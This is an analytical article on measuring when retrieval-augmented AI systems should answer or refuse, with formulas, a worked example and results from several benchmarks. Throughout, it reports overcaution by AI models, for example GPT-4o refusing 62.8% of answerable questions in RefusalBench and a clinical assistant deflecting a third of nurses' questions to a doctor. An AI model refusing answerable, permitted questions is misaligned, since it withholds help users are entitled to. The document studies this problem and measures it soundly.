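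| Judge | Unsupported responses caught (of 68) | Supported responses wrongly failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

With error rates like these, a one- or two-point gap between models on the leaderboard is weak evidence that one is more faithful.

FACTS Grounding also can't show whether a model refuses when it should, because the document always contains what the user needs. A refusal there presumably counts as failing to fulfill the request. A proper test of refusal needs both questions the system should answer and questions it should refuse.

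### Six outcomes and seven rates

With both kinds of question, each response falls into one of six cells. The letters stand for the number of responses in each.

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Should answer** | A | B | C |
| **Should refuse** | D | E | F |

C counts the false refusals, and D and E together count the missed refusals. If N is the total number of questions, the usual rates are:

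| Rate | Formula | What an evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| False refusal rate | C ÷ (A + B + C) | A standard for when to refuse |
| Missed refusal rate | (D + E) ÷ (D + E + F) | A standard for when to refuse |
| Refusal precision | F ÷ (C + F) | A standard for when to refuse |
| Refusal recall | F ÷ (D + E + F) | A standard for when to refuse |
| Coverage | (A + B + D + E) ÷ N | Only a way to recognise refusals |
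| Selective accuracy | (A + D) ÷ (A + B + D + E) | Reference answers |
| Overall accuracy | (A + D) ÷ N | Reference answers |

Refusal precision is the share of refusals that were right, and refusal recall is the share of required refusals that the system made. Refusal recall and the missed refusal rate add to 100%, so reporting both is redundant. Overall accuracy equals coverage multiplied by selective accuracy.

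The first four rates depend on the standard used to sort questions into rows. Under the evidence standard, cell D, which contains correct answers that count as failures, can be large. Under the ability standard, cells B and D are nearly empty, because the top row by definition contains the questions the model gets right.

Authors also use different names for the same rates. In *MuninAI*, "precision" means selective accuracy, not refusal precision. Cheng and colleagues call selective accuracy "attempted accuracy" and also report a "hedging rate", the share of questions not attempted. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) reports the error rate among answered questions, which is 100% minus selective accuracy, and a score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

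### A worked example

In an invented example, a system receives 100 questions and retrieves sufficient context for 60 of them. Its developer tries a loose prompt, which asks for an answer based on the passages, and a strict one, which also tells the model to refuse if the passages don't contain the answer.

| | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose prompt, sufficient context (60) | 50 | 8 | 2 |
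| Loose prompt, insufficient context (40) | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Strict prompt, sufficient context (60) | 43 | 4 | 13 |
| Strict prompt, insufficient context (40) | 2 | 3 | 35 |

Under the evidence standard, the rates are:

| Rate | Loose prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| False refusal rate | 2 ÷ 60 = 3.3% | 13 ÷ 60 = 21.7% |
| Missed refusal rate | 35 ÷ 40 = 87.5% | 5 ÷ 40 = 12.5% |
| Refusal precision | 5 ÷ 7 = 71.4% | 35 ÷ 48 = 72.9% |
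| Refusal recall | 5 ÷ 40 = 12.5% | 35 ÷ 40 = 87.5% |
| Coverage | 93 ÷ 100 = 93% | 52 ÷ 100 = 52% |
| Selective accuracy | 65 ÷ 93 = 69.9% | 45 ÷ 52 = 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 65 ÷ 100 = 65% | 45 ÷ 100 = 45% |

The strict prompt raises selective accuracy from 69.9% to 86.5%, but the number of correct answers falls from 65 to 45. A developer who looks only at selective accuracy would miss this loss and keep the strict prompt. Compared with the loose prompt, it produces 41 more refusals, 20 fewer correct answers and 21 fewer wrong ones. Which prompt is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which none of the rates in the table measure.

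Refusal precision hardly differs between the two prompts, although they behave very differently. It also depends heavily on how many questions have insufficient context. Suppose the strict prompt kept its false and missed refusal rates, but better search left only 10 questions in 100 with insufficient context. The system would then make about 9 proper refusals and about 20 false ones, and its refusal precision would drop from 73% to 31%. Precision measured on a test set full of unanswerable questions is therefore a poor guide to the precision of a system whose search usually succeeds.

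The ability standard gives a different count of false refusals. If every question the model answered under the strict prompt had the same result under the loose prompt, then 20 of the 48 strict refusals replaced correct answers, 7 with sufficient context and 13 without. All 20 are false refusals by the ability standard. By the evidence standard, the false refusals are the 13 with sufficient context, including 6 on questions that the model had already refused or answered wrongly under the loose prompt.

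This calculation requires comparing the two responses to each question. Totals show only the net change, so a prompt that loses 30 correct answers and gains 10 others would look the same as one that only loses 20.

### How the same effects appear in published results

FACTS Search, a companion to FACTS Grounding, has 1,884 questions that models answer with the help of a web search tool. Every question has a known answer. Here are four of the fifteen models that Cheng and colleagues tested, with the paper's "attempted accuracy" under its other name:

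| Model | Not attempted | Selective accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% |
| o3 | 7.3% | 80.7% | 74.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 22.2% | 89.7% | 69.8% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 26.9% | 88.9% | 65.0% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet has the highest selective accuracy of the fifteen models but ranks sixth in overall accuracy. Its answers are correct more often than o3's, but it gives fewer correct answers in total, so either model could be called more accurate, depending on the measure.

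Including unanswerable questions can also change the result of a comparison. *MARO* compares several systems on 100 questions about Korean policy reports, 10 of which are unanswerable. On the 90 answerable questions, one system beat a strict system by 0.141 points, a statistically significant lead. Over all 100 questions, the lead shrank to 0.060, which could be due to chance, because the strict system received full credit for its clean refusals on the other 10. Two other systems also beat the strict one on the answerable questions but scored slightly below it over all 100.

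The strict system falsely refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable questions in each run. In about half of these cases, the search had returned at least one of the passages that the question was written from, and the paper attributes these refusals to the strict instruction. That is probably right for some, but the search had returned all of those passages in only one case per run. If a question needed more than one of them, the refusal may have been proper under the evidence standard.

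### RefusalBench

The most detailed test of these two errors comes from Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*. They took questions with good evidence and damaged them. The first of their two test sets starts from 100 questions that all the leading models in the study had answered correctly from a Wikipedia passage. Language models then rewrote the question or the passage to introduce one of six kinds of flaw:

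| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question is about the weight of "the bat", and the passage mentions both a baseball bat and the animal |
| Contradiction | The passage gives a company's revenue as $10 million and as $12 million |
| Missing information | The question asks who the chief executive is, and the passage describes only the products |
| False premise | The question asks why the company's Mars division failed, and there is no such division |
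| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for the average salary, and the passage gives the salaries of two employees out of fifty |
| Request for an opinion | The question asks whether the company is a good investment, and the passage gives only the share price |

Each flaw comes in three intensities. At the lowest, a competent reader can resolve the flaw, so the model should still answer. At the other two, it should refuse. The lowest-intensity cases therefore measure false refusals, and the rest measure missed refusals.

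Four models wrote the damaged versions, following 176 rewriting instructions, and a version entered the benchmark only if all four approved it. The single-passage test set has 1,600 cases, 536 of them low-intensity. The other test set has 1,506 cases with ten passages each, some of them irrelevant, and 450 of these cases are low-intensity. An expert checked 180 cases from each set and accepted 93.1% of the single-passage cases and 88.3% of the ten-passage cases.

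Under the prompt, the model must answer only from the passages or else reply with a code that names the flaw, so the benchmark follows the evidence standard. Muhamed and colleagues tested over 30 models, all since superseded. No leading model kept both error rates low. On single passages, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made but refused 62.8% of the questions it should have answered. The smaller o4-mini missed 21.5% and falsely refused 17.8%. The Claude models were in between, missing about 11% and falsely refusing 32–42%. Across models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.78, so a model with fewer errors of one kind usually had more of the other.

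The 62.8% figure is better read as a measure of how GPT-4o handles slightly messy evidence, which real documents often contain, than as a sign that it would refuse most ordinary questions. GPT-4o had answered the undamaged versions correctly, and the low-intensity cases are designed to look suspicious. The prompt also describes six reasons to refuse, with an example of each, which may well encourage refusals.

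The benchmark's main measure, "refusal accuracy", is stricter than refusal recall because it counts a refusal only if the model also gives the right reason. The best result on single passages was 73.0%, from Claude Sonnet 4, and the best on several passages was 47.4%, from DeepSeek-R1. The models refused correctly more often than these figures show. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to refuse in only about 11% of the cases where it should have, so more than half of its shortfall came from giving the wrong reason. When a single passage had the wrong level of detail, models refused 94% of the time on average, but most of these refusals cited missing information as the reason. This is a minor mistake for a user who only needs to know that the passage doesn't settle the question.

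The drop with ten passages is more worrying because the models often didn't refuse at all. When the necessary information was missing, they answered 57% of the time on average, compared with 12% for single passages. The expert rejected 13% of the sampled ten-passage cases of this kind, so in a few of them the answer may still have been in another passage. A system that retrieves five or ten passages per question is closer to this harder test.

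Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably improved refusal accuracy. It roughly tripled from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to the 70-billion-parameter version, but in the Qwen 1.5 family it stayed below 17% at every size up to 72 billion. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before responding improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

RefusalBench also reports an average that hides refusals. On the ten-passage set, 95.9% of GPT-4o's answers passed a strict check of relevance and support, the highest rate of any leading model. But GPT-4o answered only 49 of the 450 questions it should have answered, while Amazon's Nova Premier answered 357. If refusals count as zero, Nova Premier scores 68.0% and GPT-4o about 10%.

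Muhamed and colleagues average a model's accuracy on the questions it should answer with its refusal accuracy on the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average on single passages, 65.3%, from 57.7% and 73.0%. A model can't get a high average by always refusing or always answering, but weighting the two accuracies equally is a choice. In the invented example (ignoring the reasons for refusing), the average would rise from 47.9% with the loose prompt to 79.6% with the strict one, even though the strict prompt gives 20 fewer correct answers. Most of this loss doesn't lower the average because 13 of those 20 answers came from insufficient context, where the evidence standard gives no credit for being right.

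*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) proposes a related measure that pairs sufficient and insufficient contexts. The score depends on whether the model's response changes with the evidence, so it falls when the model refuses or answers too often.

### Recognising a refusal in text

To calculate any of the seven rates, an evaluator must be able to tell a refusal from an answer. RefusalBench makes this easy by requiring a code for refusals. Bal and Puhan instruct the model to use a fixed sentence, "Insufficient evidence in provided sources", which software can search for. But most systems in use reply in ordinary language, and a model may paraphrase even a sentence it has been told to use.

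The simplest refusal detector checks a response for phrases such as "I don't know" and "cannot answer". It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses refusals that use other wording, such as "The passages do not name the singer". It also flags some answers as refusals, such as "I don't know the year, but the singer was Tami Lynn", which contains a listed phrase but answers the question. *MARO* warns that a detector with only two categories treats hedged responses inconsistently.

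A model judge handles paraphrase better. In FACTS Search, Gemini 2.0 Flash compares each response with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The judge in RefusalBench looks for a refusal code even when the model has surrounded it with other text. For another FACTS benchmark, which tests recall without documents, Cheng and colleagues added an "unknown" label for uncertain judgments and averaged three gradings of each response. They found that the extra label made the grading more accurate.

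Even a human judge would find some responses hard to classify. A model that answers two parts of a question and declines the third has neither fully answered nor fully refused. "The handbook does not mention pets" is a correct answer if the user asks what the staff handbook says about pets, but a refusal if the user asks whether dogs are allowed. A judge could also mistake a premise denial, such as the one about copper horse armor, for a refusal. An evaluator has to write rules for such cases before counting anything, and readers need those rules to interpret the rates.

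Scoring rules can also reward or penalise refusals by accident. *Eywa* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, gives an example from LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. As implemented there, the scorer can give credit for a refusal when the exact wording of the reference answer does not appear in the retrieved text. This is reasonable if the answer is missing, but the text may contain it in other words. *Eywa* therefore defines an alternative score that gives such refusals zero.

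*F-DACE* (2026) shows how much a judge's instructions can change a score. Its system advises retailers and declines to recommend an action when the evidence doesn't justify one. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the system's answers to 24 test questions. The same answers averaged 1.000 when the instructions counted a justified refusal as relevant and 0.804 when they did not. For the questions that asked for the best action to take, the average under the stricter instructions was 0.438.

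Detection errors also distort comparisons between systems that refuse at different rates, because the detector has more refusals to miss in a more cautious system. In the invented example, the strict prompt produced 48 refusals. If a phrase list missed 10 of them and the grader marked them as wrong answers, selective accuracy would fall from 86.5% to 45 ÷ 62 = 72.6%, and most of the strict prompt's apparent advantage would disappear. The loose prompt produced only 7 refusals, so the same detector would barely change that prompt's score.

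## What an instruction to use only the retrieved text changes

GRAB-RAG, the benchmark behind Setiawan's results, avoids these detection errors by making the model state whether it is refusing. Software forces every response into four fields: a decision ("answer" or "abstain"), the answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a brief explanation. Each model also gets the same questions and passages under several prompts, so the benchmark can isolate the effect of adding a single sentence.

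### Good, mixed, missing and altered passages

The benchmark has 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, whose questions usually need facts from two Wikipedia passages. Each question comes with five passages, in up to four versions:

| Version | The five passages | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | All support the right answer | Answer |
| Degraded | Three support it, and two rank highly in the search but lack the answer | Answer |
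| Missing | All five rank highly but lack the answer | Refuse |
| Misleading | One supporting passage with a wrong answer swapped in, and four that lack the answer | Refuse |

Each question has only one or two supporting passages, so copies of them fill the remaining places. This makes the supportive version easier than real search results, where the answer may appear once among several distracting passages.

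For the misleading version, software found a usable swap for 532 questions. In one altered passage, Jaime Jarrín becomes president of India instead of Ram Nath Kovind. Other swaps are less convincing. For example, one makes the Samuel Adams Brewery Indonesia's opponent. Setiawan judged 26 of 200 sampled swaps to be broken in this way, but excluding them barely changed the results.

The three models are Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Setiawan's two main measures are versions of the missed and false refusal rates:

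- *Hallucination when should abstain* is the share of questions with missing or misleading passages that the model answers. An answer counts as a failure even if it happens to be right.
- *False abstention cost* is the share of questions within the model's ability that it refuses. A question is within its ability if the model answers it correctly from supportive passages under a prompt that permits refusal.

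False abstention cost counts only questions within a model's ability, and a question the model declines because it is permitted to refuse never enters that set. With supportive passages, the false abstention cost of the permission is therefore zero by definition, however many correct answers the permission removes. Coverage, the plain answer rate, does show this loss.

### What one added sentence did

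Setiawan's baseline prompt already restricts the model to the context. The added sentence only tells it to choose "abstain" if the context does not contain enough information.

With supportive passages, the added sentence lowered the average answer rate from 91.7% to 79.3%. Across the three models, 378 of 3,000 responses changed from an answer to a refusal. Of those 378 answers, 173 (45.8%) had matched the reference answer and 205 (54.2%) had not. For example, a refusal replaced the correct answer "Jordan Fisher" to a question about who was playing at halftime in the Pro Bowl. Another replaced the wrong answer "Tom Kane" to a question about who plays Yoda in *Revenge of the Sith*, where the reference answer is Frank Oz.

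At first sight, a split of 54 to 46 suggests that the models mostly gave up bad answers. But about 43% of the baseline's answers failed to match the reference anyway, so random refusals would have produced a split of 43 to 57. The models chose what to refuse only somewhat better than chance. Setiawan's published rates imply roughly these results per 100 questions with supportive passages:

| | Baseline | With the added sentence |
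|---|---|---|
| Matched the reference | 52 | 46 |
| Did not match | 40 | 33 |
| Refused | 8 | 21 |

Selective accuracy therefore rose only from 57% to about 59%, in exchange for 13 more refusals per 100 questions.

The true loss of correct answers is probably larger, because Setiawan counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference exactly, ignoring details such as capitals and punctuation. According to an appendix, only 71 of the 205 "wrong" answers shared no words with the reference. Setiawan calls the other 134 near-misses. Some of these must be right answers in a different form, while others may be wrong in a detail such as a date. If all 134 were right, 81% of the answers given up would have been correct, so the real share is between 46% and 81%. Exact matching also undercounts the baseline's correct answers, so the comparison with chance is approximate too.

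The models varied widely around this average. The next table gives the share of questions each model answered before and after the change, averaged over the two question sets.

| Model | Supportive passages | Missing passages | Misleading passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 87.2% → 59.6% | 14.9% → 0.5% | 56.3% → 28.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8% → 89.3% | 3.3% → 0.5% | 64.9% → 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.1% → 88.9% | 0.3% → 0.0% | 53.6% → 45.4% |

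Phi-4-mini accounts for about three-quarters of the fall with supportive passages. It is also the only model that answered far less often when the answer was missing, and nearly all of that improvement came from Natural Questions, where its answer rate fell from 26.7% to 1.0%. Llama and Qwen already refused at least 96% of the questions whose answer was missing. The baseline prompt didn't tell them when to refuse, but the form's "abstain" option was apparently enough. For Qwen, the added sentence removed about three answers per 100 questions with supportive passages. When the answer was missing, Qwen was already giving almost no answers for the sentence to prevent.

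The instruction might help more in a system that replies in free text, with no such option. GRAB-RAG can't show how much more, because all its prompts use the form.

### Why permission to refuse does not catch false passages

When one of the passages was misleading, the models still answered 41.6% of the questions after the instruction was added, down from 58.2%. About 63% of these answers repeated the planted error.

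A model following the instruction has to judge whether the passages contain enough information, not whether the information is true. An altered passage counts as sufficient context, and a careful reader who knew nothing about Indian politics would also name Jaime Jarrín as president. The 41.6% therefore reflects the limits of the instruction more than a failure to follow it.

The fall from 58.2% also isn't good evidence that the models noticed something wrong. Phi-4-mini answered far fewer questions with misleading passages than the other models did, but it also answered far fewer with supportive passages. Setiawan divided each model's answer rate on misleading passages by its rate on supportive ones, averaging over all the prompts and checks in the study. The ratios were similar, at 48.0% for Qwen, 48.7% for Phi and 51.1% for Llama, which suggests that Phi is more cautious in general rather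 than better at spotting errors.

When given misleading passages, models refused to answer much more often on HotpotQA (81.7% of the time) than on Natural Questions (52.4%). Setiawan suggests that changing a name in a two-step question breaks the link between the steps, which a model may notice. A simpler possible explanation is that many of these refusals were correct responses to incomplete evidence. A HotpotQA question needs two supporting passages, and the misleading version contains only one of them, altered, along with four irrelevant ones. Natural Questions is a cleaner test of resistance to false passages because one passage is enough to answer each question. With the added sentence, Phi answered 43.1% of the misleading Natural Questions items, Qwen 71.3% and Llama 74.3%.

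### Reasoning first, or checking against memory

Setiawan also tried three more elaborate policies. One tells the model to reason step by step about whether the context is sufficient and then decide. The other two call the model a second time, without any passages, to see whether its memory agrees with them. The *answer comparison* works like this:

1. The model answers from the passages, with permission to refuse. If it refuses, so does the system.
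2. The model answers the same question from memory. If it has no answer, or reports a confidence below 50, the system keeps the answer from the passages.
3. If the two answers consist of nearly the same words, the system keeps the answer from the passages. Otherwise it refuses.

The *contradiction check* replaces the last step. An entailment model compares each passage with the remembered answer, and the system refuses to answer if any passage contradicts it.

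| Policy | Answered, misleading passages | Answered, supportive passages | False abstention cost, supportive | False abstention cost, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Permission to refuse | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition | 8.7% |
| Reasoning about sufficiency | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Answer comparison | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

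The instruction to reason first helped little, and almost all of the gain came from Phi. Llama even answered slightly more of the misleading HotpotQA questions with it. This was hardly a fair test of reasoning, because the form puts the decision in its first field and the explanation in its last, and the software doesn't let the model write anything before the form. The model therefore had to choose "answer" or "abstain" before it wrote any of its reasoning.

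Thakur and colleagues provide a better test with their *Minecraft* questions. They ran 13 models with and without a mode that writes out reasoning before the answer. With passages from a single search, the mode's effect on correct refusals varied by model. Without passages, it significantly lowered correct refusals in eight models and raised them in none. Most of the lost refusals became premise denials, where the model answered that a new item does not exist.

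Comparing answers with memory caught most of the misleading passages, but it also led to refusals on half of the questions that the same models could answer correctly from good passages. The small models scored only 12% from memory, so when their memory disagreed with a passage, the memory was usually wrong. Their stated confidence didn't help either, since it averaged 91 out of 100 when they answered from memory. On HotpotQA, Phi declined to answer from memory 95% of the time, so there was rarely a remembered answer to compare.

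Correcting Llama's remembered answers would solve only part of the problem. In a diagnostic test on Natural Questions, Setiawan gave the contradiction check the right answer instead of the one Llama remembered. The false abstention cost fell from 30.5% to 1.1% with supportive passages, but only from 63.9% to 58.3% with degraded ones, probably because the entailment model classifies some irrelevant passages as contradictions. Real searches usually return both relevant and irrelevant passages, so the check would still refuse far too often even when given the right answer.

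### A prompt that discourages deflection

Some developers instead need to make a model less cautious. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. It searches 63,650 passages from 87 clinical guideline documents and gives the best three to Gemma 4 E4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters.

With the original prompt, the assistant deflected 32.7% of 312 test cases written by Kenyan nurses, typically by telling the user to see a doctor. This is poor advice for someone who may be the only medical help available. Ren's new prompt addresses the user as a clinician, treats all clinical questions as within scope, and requires the model to give concrete first steps before advising the user to refer the patient. It also lets the model name standard drugs and doses.

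Deflection fell to 3.2%. Key-fact recall, the share of an expert answer's key facts that the response contains, doubled from 0.139 to 0.279. The share of answers that a model judge rated potentially harmful rose slightly, from 12.8% to 15.7%. The judge rated one answer dangerous, but a second model identified it as standard first aid for choking. No clinician has reviewed these ratings.

Ren measured faithfulness separately, on 2,989 questions for which the model received the best guideline passages. A detector flagged suspicious answers, and GPT-5 sorted them by cause:

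| Main problem in the flagged answer | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the passages | 51 | 44 |
| Adds an unsupported claim | 28 | 55 |
| Leaves something out | 63 | 26 |
| Refuses | 27 | 7 |

Refusals fell from 27 to 7, and unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55. Ren says the prompt converted refusals into unsupported additions. That may well be true, but the totals don't show whether the same questions moved from one category to the other. Omissions fell by 37, so some of the new unsupported additions may have appeared in answers that used to be incomplete. The refusal counts include only the refusals that the detector flagged.

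The overall rate of unfaithful answers (contradictions plus additions) rose from 2.6% to 3.3%, which seems a small increase given that the answers contained twice as many key facts. Both rates are probably too low. When GPT-5 re-examined samples of 50 answers that the detector had passed, it found many more unsupported claims, implying rates of about 19% and 23%. Ren gives these estimates little weight because the judge penalised sound medical advice that was absent from the three passages. But an answer with such advice is unfaithful, even if it is correct. The higher figures may be more relevant for a nurse who needs to trace each dose to a guideline, despite the tiny samples.

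The same prompt had different effects on two other models:

| Model | Key-fact recall | Answers rated dangerous (of 312) | Flagged refusals (of 2,989) | Unsupported additions (of 2,989) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.139 → 0.279 | 0 → 1 | 27 → 7 | 28 → 55 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.297 → 0.351 | 4 → 11 | 14 → 103 | 96 → 105 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.295 → 0.420 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 59 → 90 |

Gemma 3n rarely deflected even without the prompt, so the prompt could do little to reduce deflection. It made the model's advice more specific, but that advice was sometimes badly wrong. In one answer, Gemma 3n recommended a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis. Its flagged refusals also rose sharply in the faithfulness test, even though the prompt was meant to prevent them.

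With the same encouragement, Qwen, which is about a hundred times larger, gave more correct content and no dangerous answers. When Ren also instructed it to structure the answer like a consultation, its key-fact recall reached 0.553 and its measured rate of unfaithful answers fell to 1.0%, the lowest in the study. But judging by the sample of passed answers, 96% of Qwen's answers contained something the passages did not support. Qwen probably drew heavily on accurate memory, which made its answers more correct but less faithful. The results therefore don't show that a large enough model can avoid the trade-off between faithfulness and correctness.

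### Eight sets of rules for Harry Potter

In *Structural Limits of Guardrail Optimization in Resource-Constrained RAG*, Mohammadian and Nemati repeatedly revised a system that answers questions about the Harry Potter novels, trying to get it to answer when it should and refuse when it should. The system uses Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with only half a billion parameters. The test has 175 questions: 100 that the books answer, 50 about unrelated subjects, and 25 "adjacent" ones, for example about the films' actors. The adjacent questions are the hardest to refuse because a search for them returns plenty of text about the right characters.

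Most of the eight "rule sets" changed a similarity threshold as well as the prompt. The threshold blocks a question before it reaches the model if the search finds no close match, so changes in how many questions it blocks don't show the effect of the prompt's wording. Between the third rule set and the seventh, the share of book questions that got through rose from 38% to 82%, but the share of other questions that the threshold blocked fell from 94.7% to 65.3%.

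Within each of two pairs of rule sets, the search stayed the same, so these comparisons are more informative. Between the fifth and sixth, a more permissive prompt made answers longer (15 words instead of 12) and raised their word overlap with the reference answers from 0.20 to 0.24. Between the seventh and eighth, a stronger instruction to stay within the retrieved text raised the model's refusals of adjacent questions from 12% to about 15%. There were only 25 such questions, so the difference is less than one question. The stronger instruction also raised the average response time from 21 to 26 seconds.

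Mohammadian and Nemati conclude that prompt wording could do little and that model size mattered more. They compared the original system and the seventh rule set, both with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and then ran the seventh rule set with a model three times as large:

| System | Book questions answered correctly | Other questions properly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings, 0.5B | 13% | 97.3% |
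| Seventh rule set, 0.5B | 17% | 69.3% |
| Seventh rule set, 1.5B | 6% | 80.0% |

The larger model refused more questions of every kind, including 16% of the book questions, compared with 1% for the smaller model. It lost 12 correct answers and gained one. By these figures, the original settings may have been the best of the three, because their 13% is statistically indistinguishable from 17% and they correctly refused 21 more of the questions that the books do not answer.

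The study is weak evidence about prompts in general. The original prompt already told the model to use only the books and to refuse otherwise, so the eighth rule set just reinforced an existing instruction. The model also got only 17% of the answerable questions right, so it had few correct answers to lose. The result does suggest that repeating a rule more firmly won't help a model that can't tell whether a passage answers the question.

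### Strict and loose prompts in larger models

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, compared strict and loose prompts on six much larger models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 125 questions came with short facts from the public database Wikidata, such as "Sungkyunkwan University country South Korea", instead of passages. The strict prompt told the models to use only these facts and cite the ones they used, while the loose prompts let them use their own knowledge. Canedo scored answers from 0 to 1 by how much their words overlapped with the reference answer.

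| Facts supplied | Strict prompt | Loose prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |
| Facts for a different question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| Facts for the right question | 0.579 | 0.627 |

The first two rows show that large models follow the instruction. Without useful facts, they produced almost none of the answers they could have given from memory. A reworded strict prompt, which told them to base the answer "exclusively" on the facts, had nearly the same effect (0.019 without facts), so the result doesn't depend on one phrase.

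Canedo found that the third row can't be trusted, although it is the one developers would most like to use, since it should show how many correct answers are lost to the instruction when the search succeeds. The strict prompt requires a line that starts with "Answer:", which the scoring software can find easily, while the loose prompt produces free text. Changing how the software reads free text reversed which prompt scored higher. The gap between 0.579 and 0.627 may therefore reflect the scoring and not the models.

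Canedo also retracted an earlier finding that supplying facts made answers worse on questions that required three or four steps. In that comparison, the models that received facts also had the strict prompt, while those without facts could answer from memory. When both conditions used the strict prompt, facts helped on questions of up to three steps, and the result for four steps was inconclusive. Any evaluation that removes the grounding instruction along with the passages risks the same mistake.

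Canedo measured faithfulness as the share of cited facts that were among those supplied. Asking for the evidence before the answer raised this share by 0.028 and lowered the answer score by 0.021. These changes match the expected trade-off but are small, and a response can cite supplied facts that don't support its answer. Telling the models to work step by step also slightly lowered their scores.

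### Which wordings matter, and for which models

The largest effects come from wording that changes what the model is allowed to do. Canedo's strict prompt ruled out answers from memory, and those answers disappeared. Ren's new prompt widened the assistant's scope, and most of the deflections disappeared. Setiawan's added sentence had a large effect on Phi but a much smaller one on the two models that already treated the "abstain" option as permission.

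Detailed descriptions of when to refuse, like those in RefusalBench's prompt, may also cause many false refusals. When Thakur and colleagues used that prompt with their own questions, models declined many that the documents could answer. This suggests that the prompt, as well as the models, contributes to some of the high false refusal rates in RefusalBench.

Strict prompts often change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which words caused an effect. *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a typical pair of prompts. The "guarded" prompt calls the model "careful", restricts it to the context, tells it to say "I don't know" if the answer is missing, and asks for one short sentence. The "auto" prompt just asks for an answer using the context. Even the request for one short sentence could raise the faithfulness score.

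General advice in a prompt can also be harmful. Commey added the same generic rules to the prompts of two small models and checked whether their answers cited the sources and contained the expected terms. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 26 passes out of 30 to 9, while Llama 3 8B rose from 19 to 22. Chance could easily explain Llama's change, but not Qwen's. Commey also tried a version that explicitly told the models to keep to the sources, but both still scored lower than with the original prompts, with 21 passes for Qwen and 16 for Llama. These checks measure format compliance as much as faithfulness, so some failures may be correct answers without a citation.

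Models differ partly because some are more cautious to begin with. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how models use supplied documents, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 25.9% of questions on average despite having enough information to answer them. The figure was 8.3% for GPT-4.1, 6.5% for GPT-5 and 2.8% for GPT-4.1 mini. Claude Sonnet 4 also noticed every contradiction between sources, while many other models relied on one source and missed the conflict. A stricter prompt can prevent few additional wrong answers from a model this cautious, but it may still make the model withhold correct ones.

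Models also differ in how well they can judge the evidence, and the prompt's wording can't give them that ability. Phi became more cautious with both good and bad passages, and Gemma 3n became more specific but not more accurate. The models Canedo tested varied widely even when the prompt let them use their own knowledge. When given facts for a different question, GPT-5 scored 0.387, slightly higher than with no facts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.027.

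## Refusing questions the model could answer from memory

In Fasolino's example, irrelevant passages led the model to withhold Kaepernick's team, which left the user worse off than if the system had not searched at all. Under the ability standard, detecting such a false refusal requires asking the same question twice, once without passages to establish that the model can answer it, and once with irrelevant passages to see whether it still does.

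Zhou and colleagues ran both tests on whole question sets to find out how often irrelevant passages have this effect and whether training can prevent it.

### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Zhou and colleagues first test what the model knows without passages. For each question, they sample 16 answers with some randomness in the choice of words, and also take the answer the model gives when it always picks the likeliest next word. They use the results to sort the questions into four categories. They call a question "highly known" if the model answers it correctly under various prompts, and "unknown" if the model never answers it correctly, even in the random samples. "Maybe known" and "weakly known" questions fall in between. The model should answer the highly known and maybe known questions and refuse the rest.

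The researchers then vary the passages. A refusal is justified only if the model can't answer from memory and no passage supplies the answer. In their example of a false refusal, the question is when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended. The model can answer from memory that it was 20 February, but it replies "I don't know" when the retrieved passage is about the first Olympic monobob event. The same reply is justified when the question is who won the 2022 Citrus Bowl, because the model can't answer from memory and the passage describes a different American football game.

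Zhou and colleagues searched for irrelevant passages that resembled the question in wording and meaning but did not support the answer, so the test is close to what happens when a real search fails. The questions were simple factual ones that a single document can answer. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B in Chinese and Llama 3.1 8B in English because each model had more knowledge in that language.

### What ten irrelevant passages did

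These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B before any extra training. The middle three columns cover only the questions it should have been able to answer from memory, about half of the total.

| Passages in the prompt | Known questions: correct | wrong | refused | All questions: correct answer or proper refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 21.7% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Ten irrelevant | 14.5% | 50.0% | 35.5% | 29.0% |
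| One supporting, nine irrelevant | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 86.3% |

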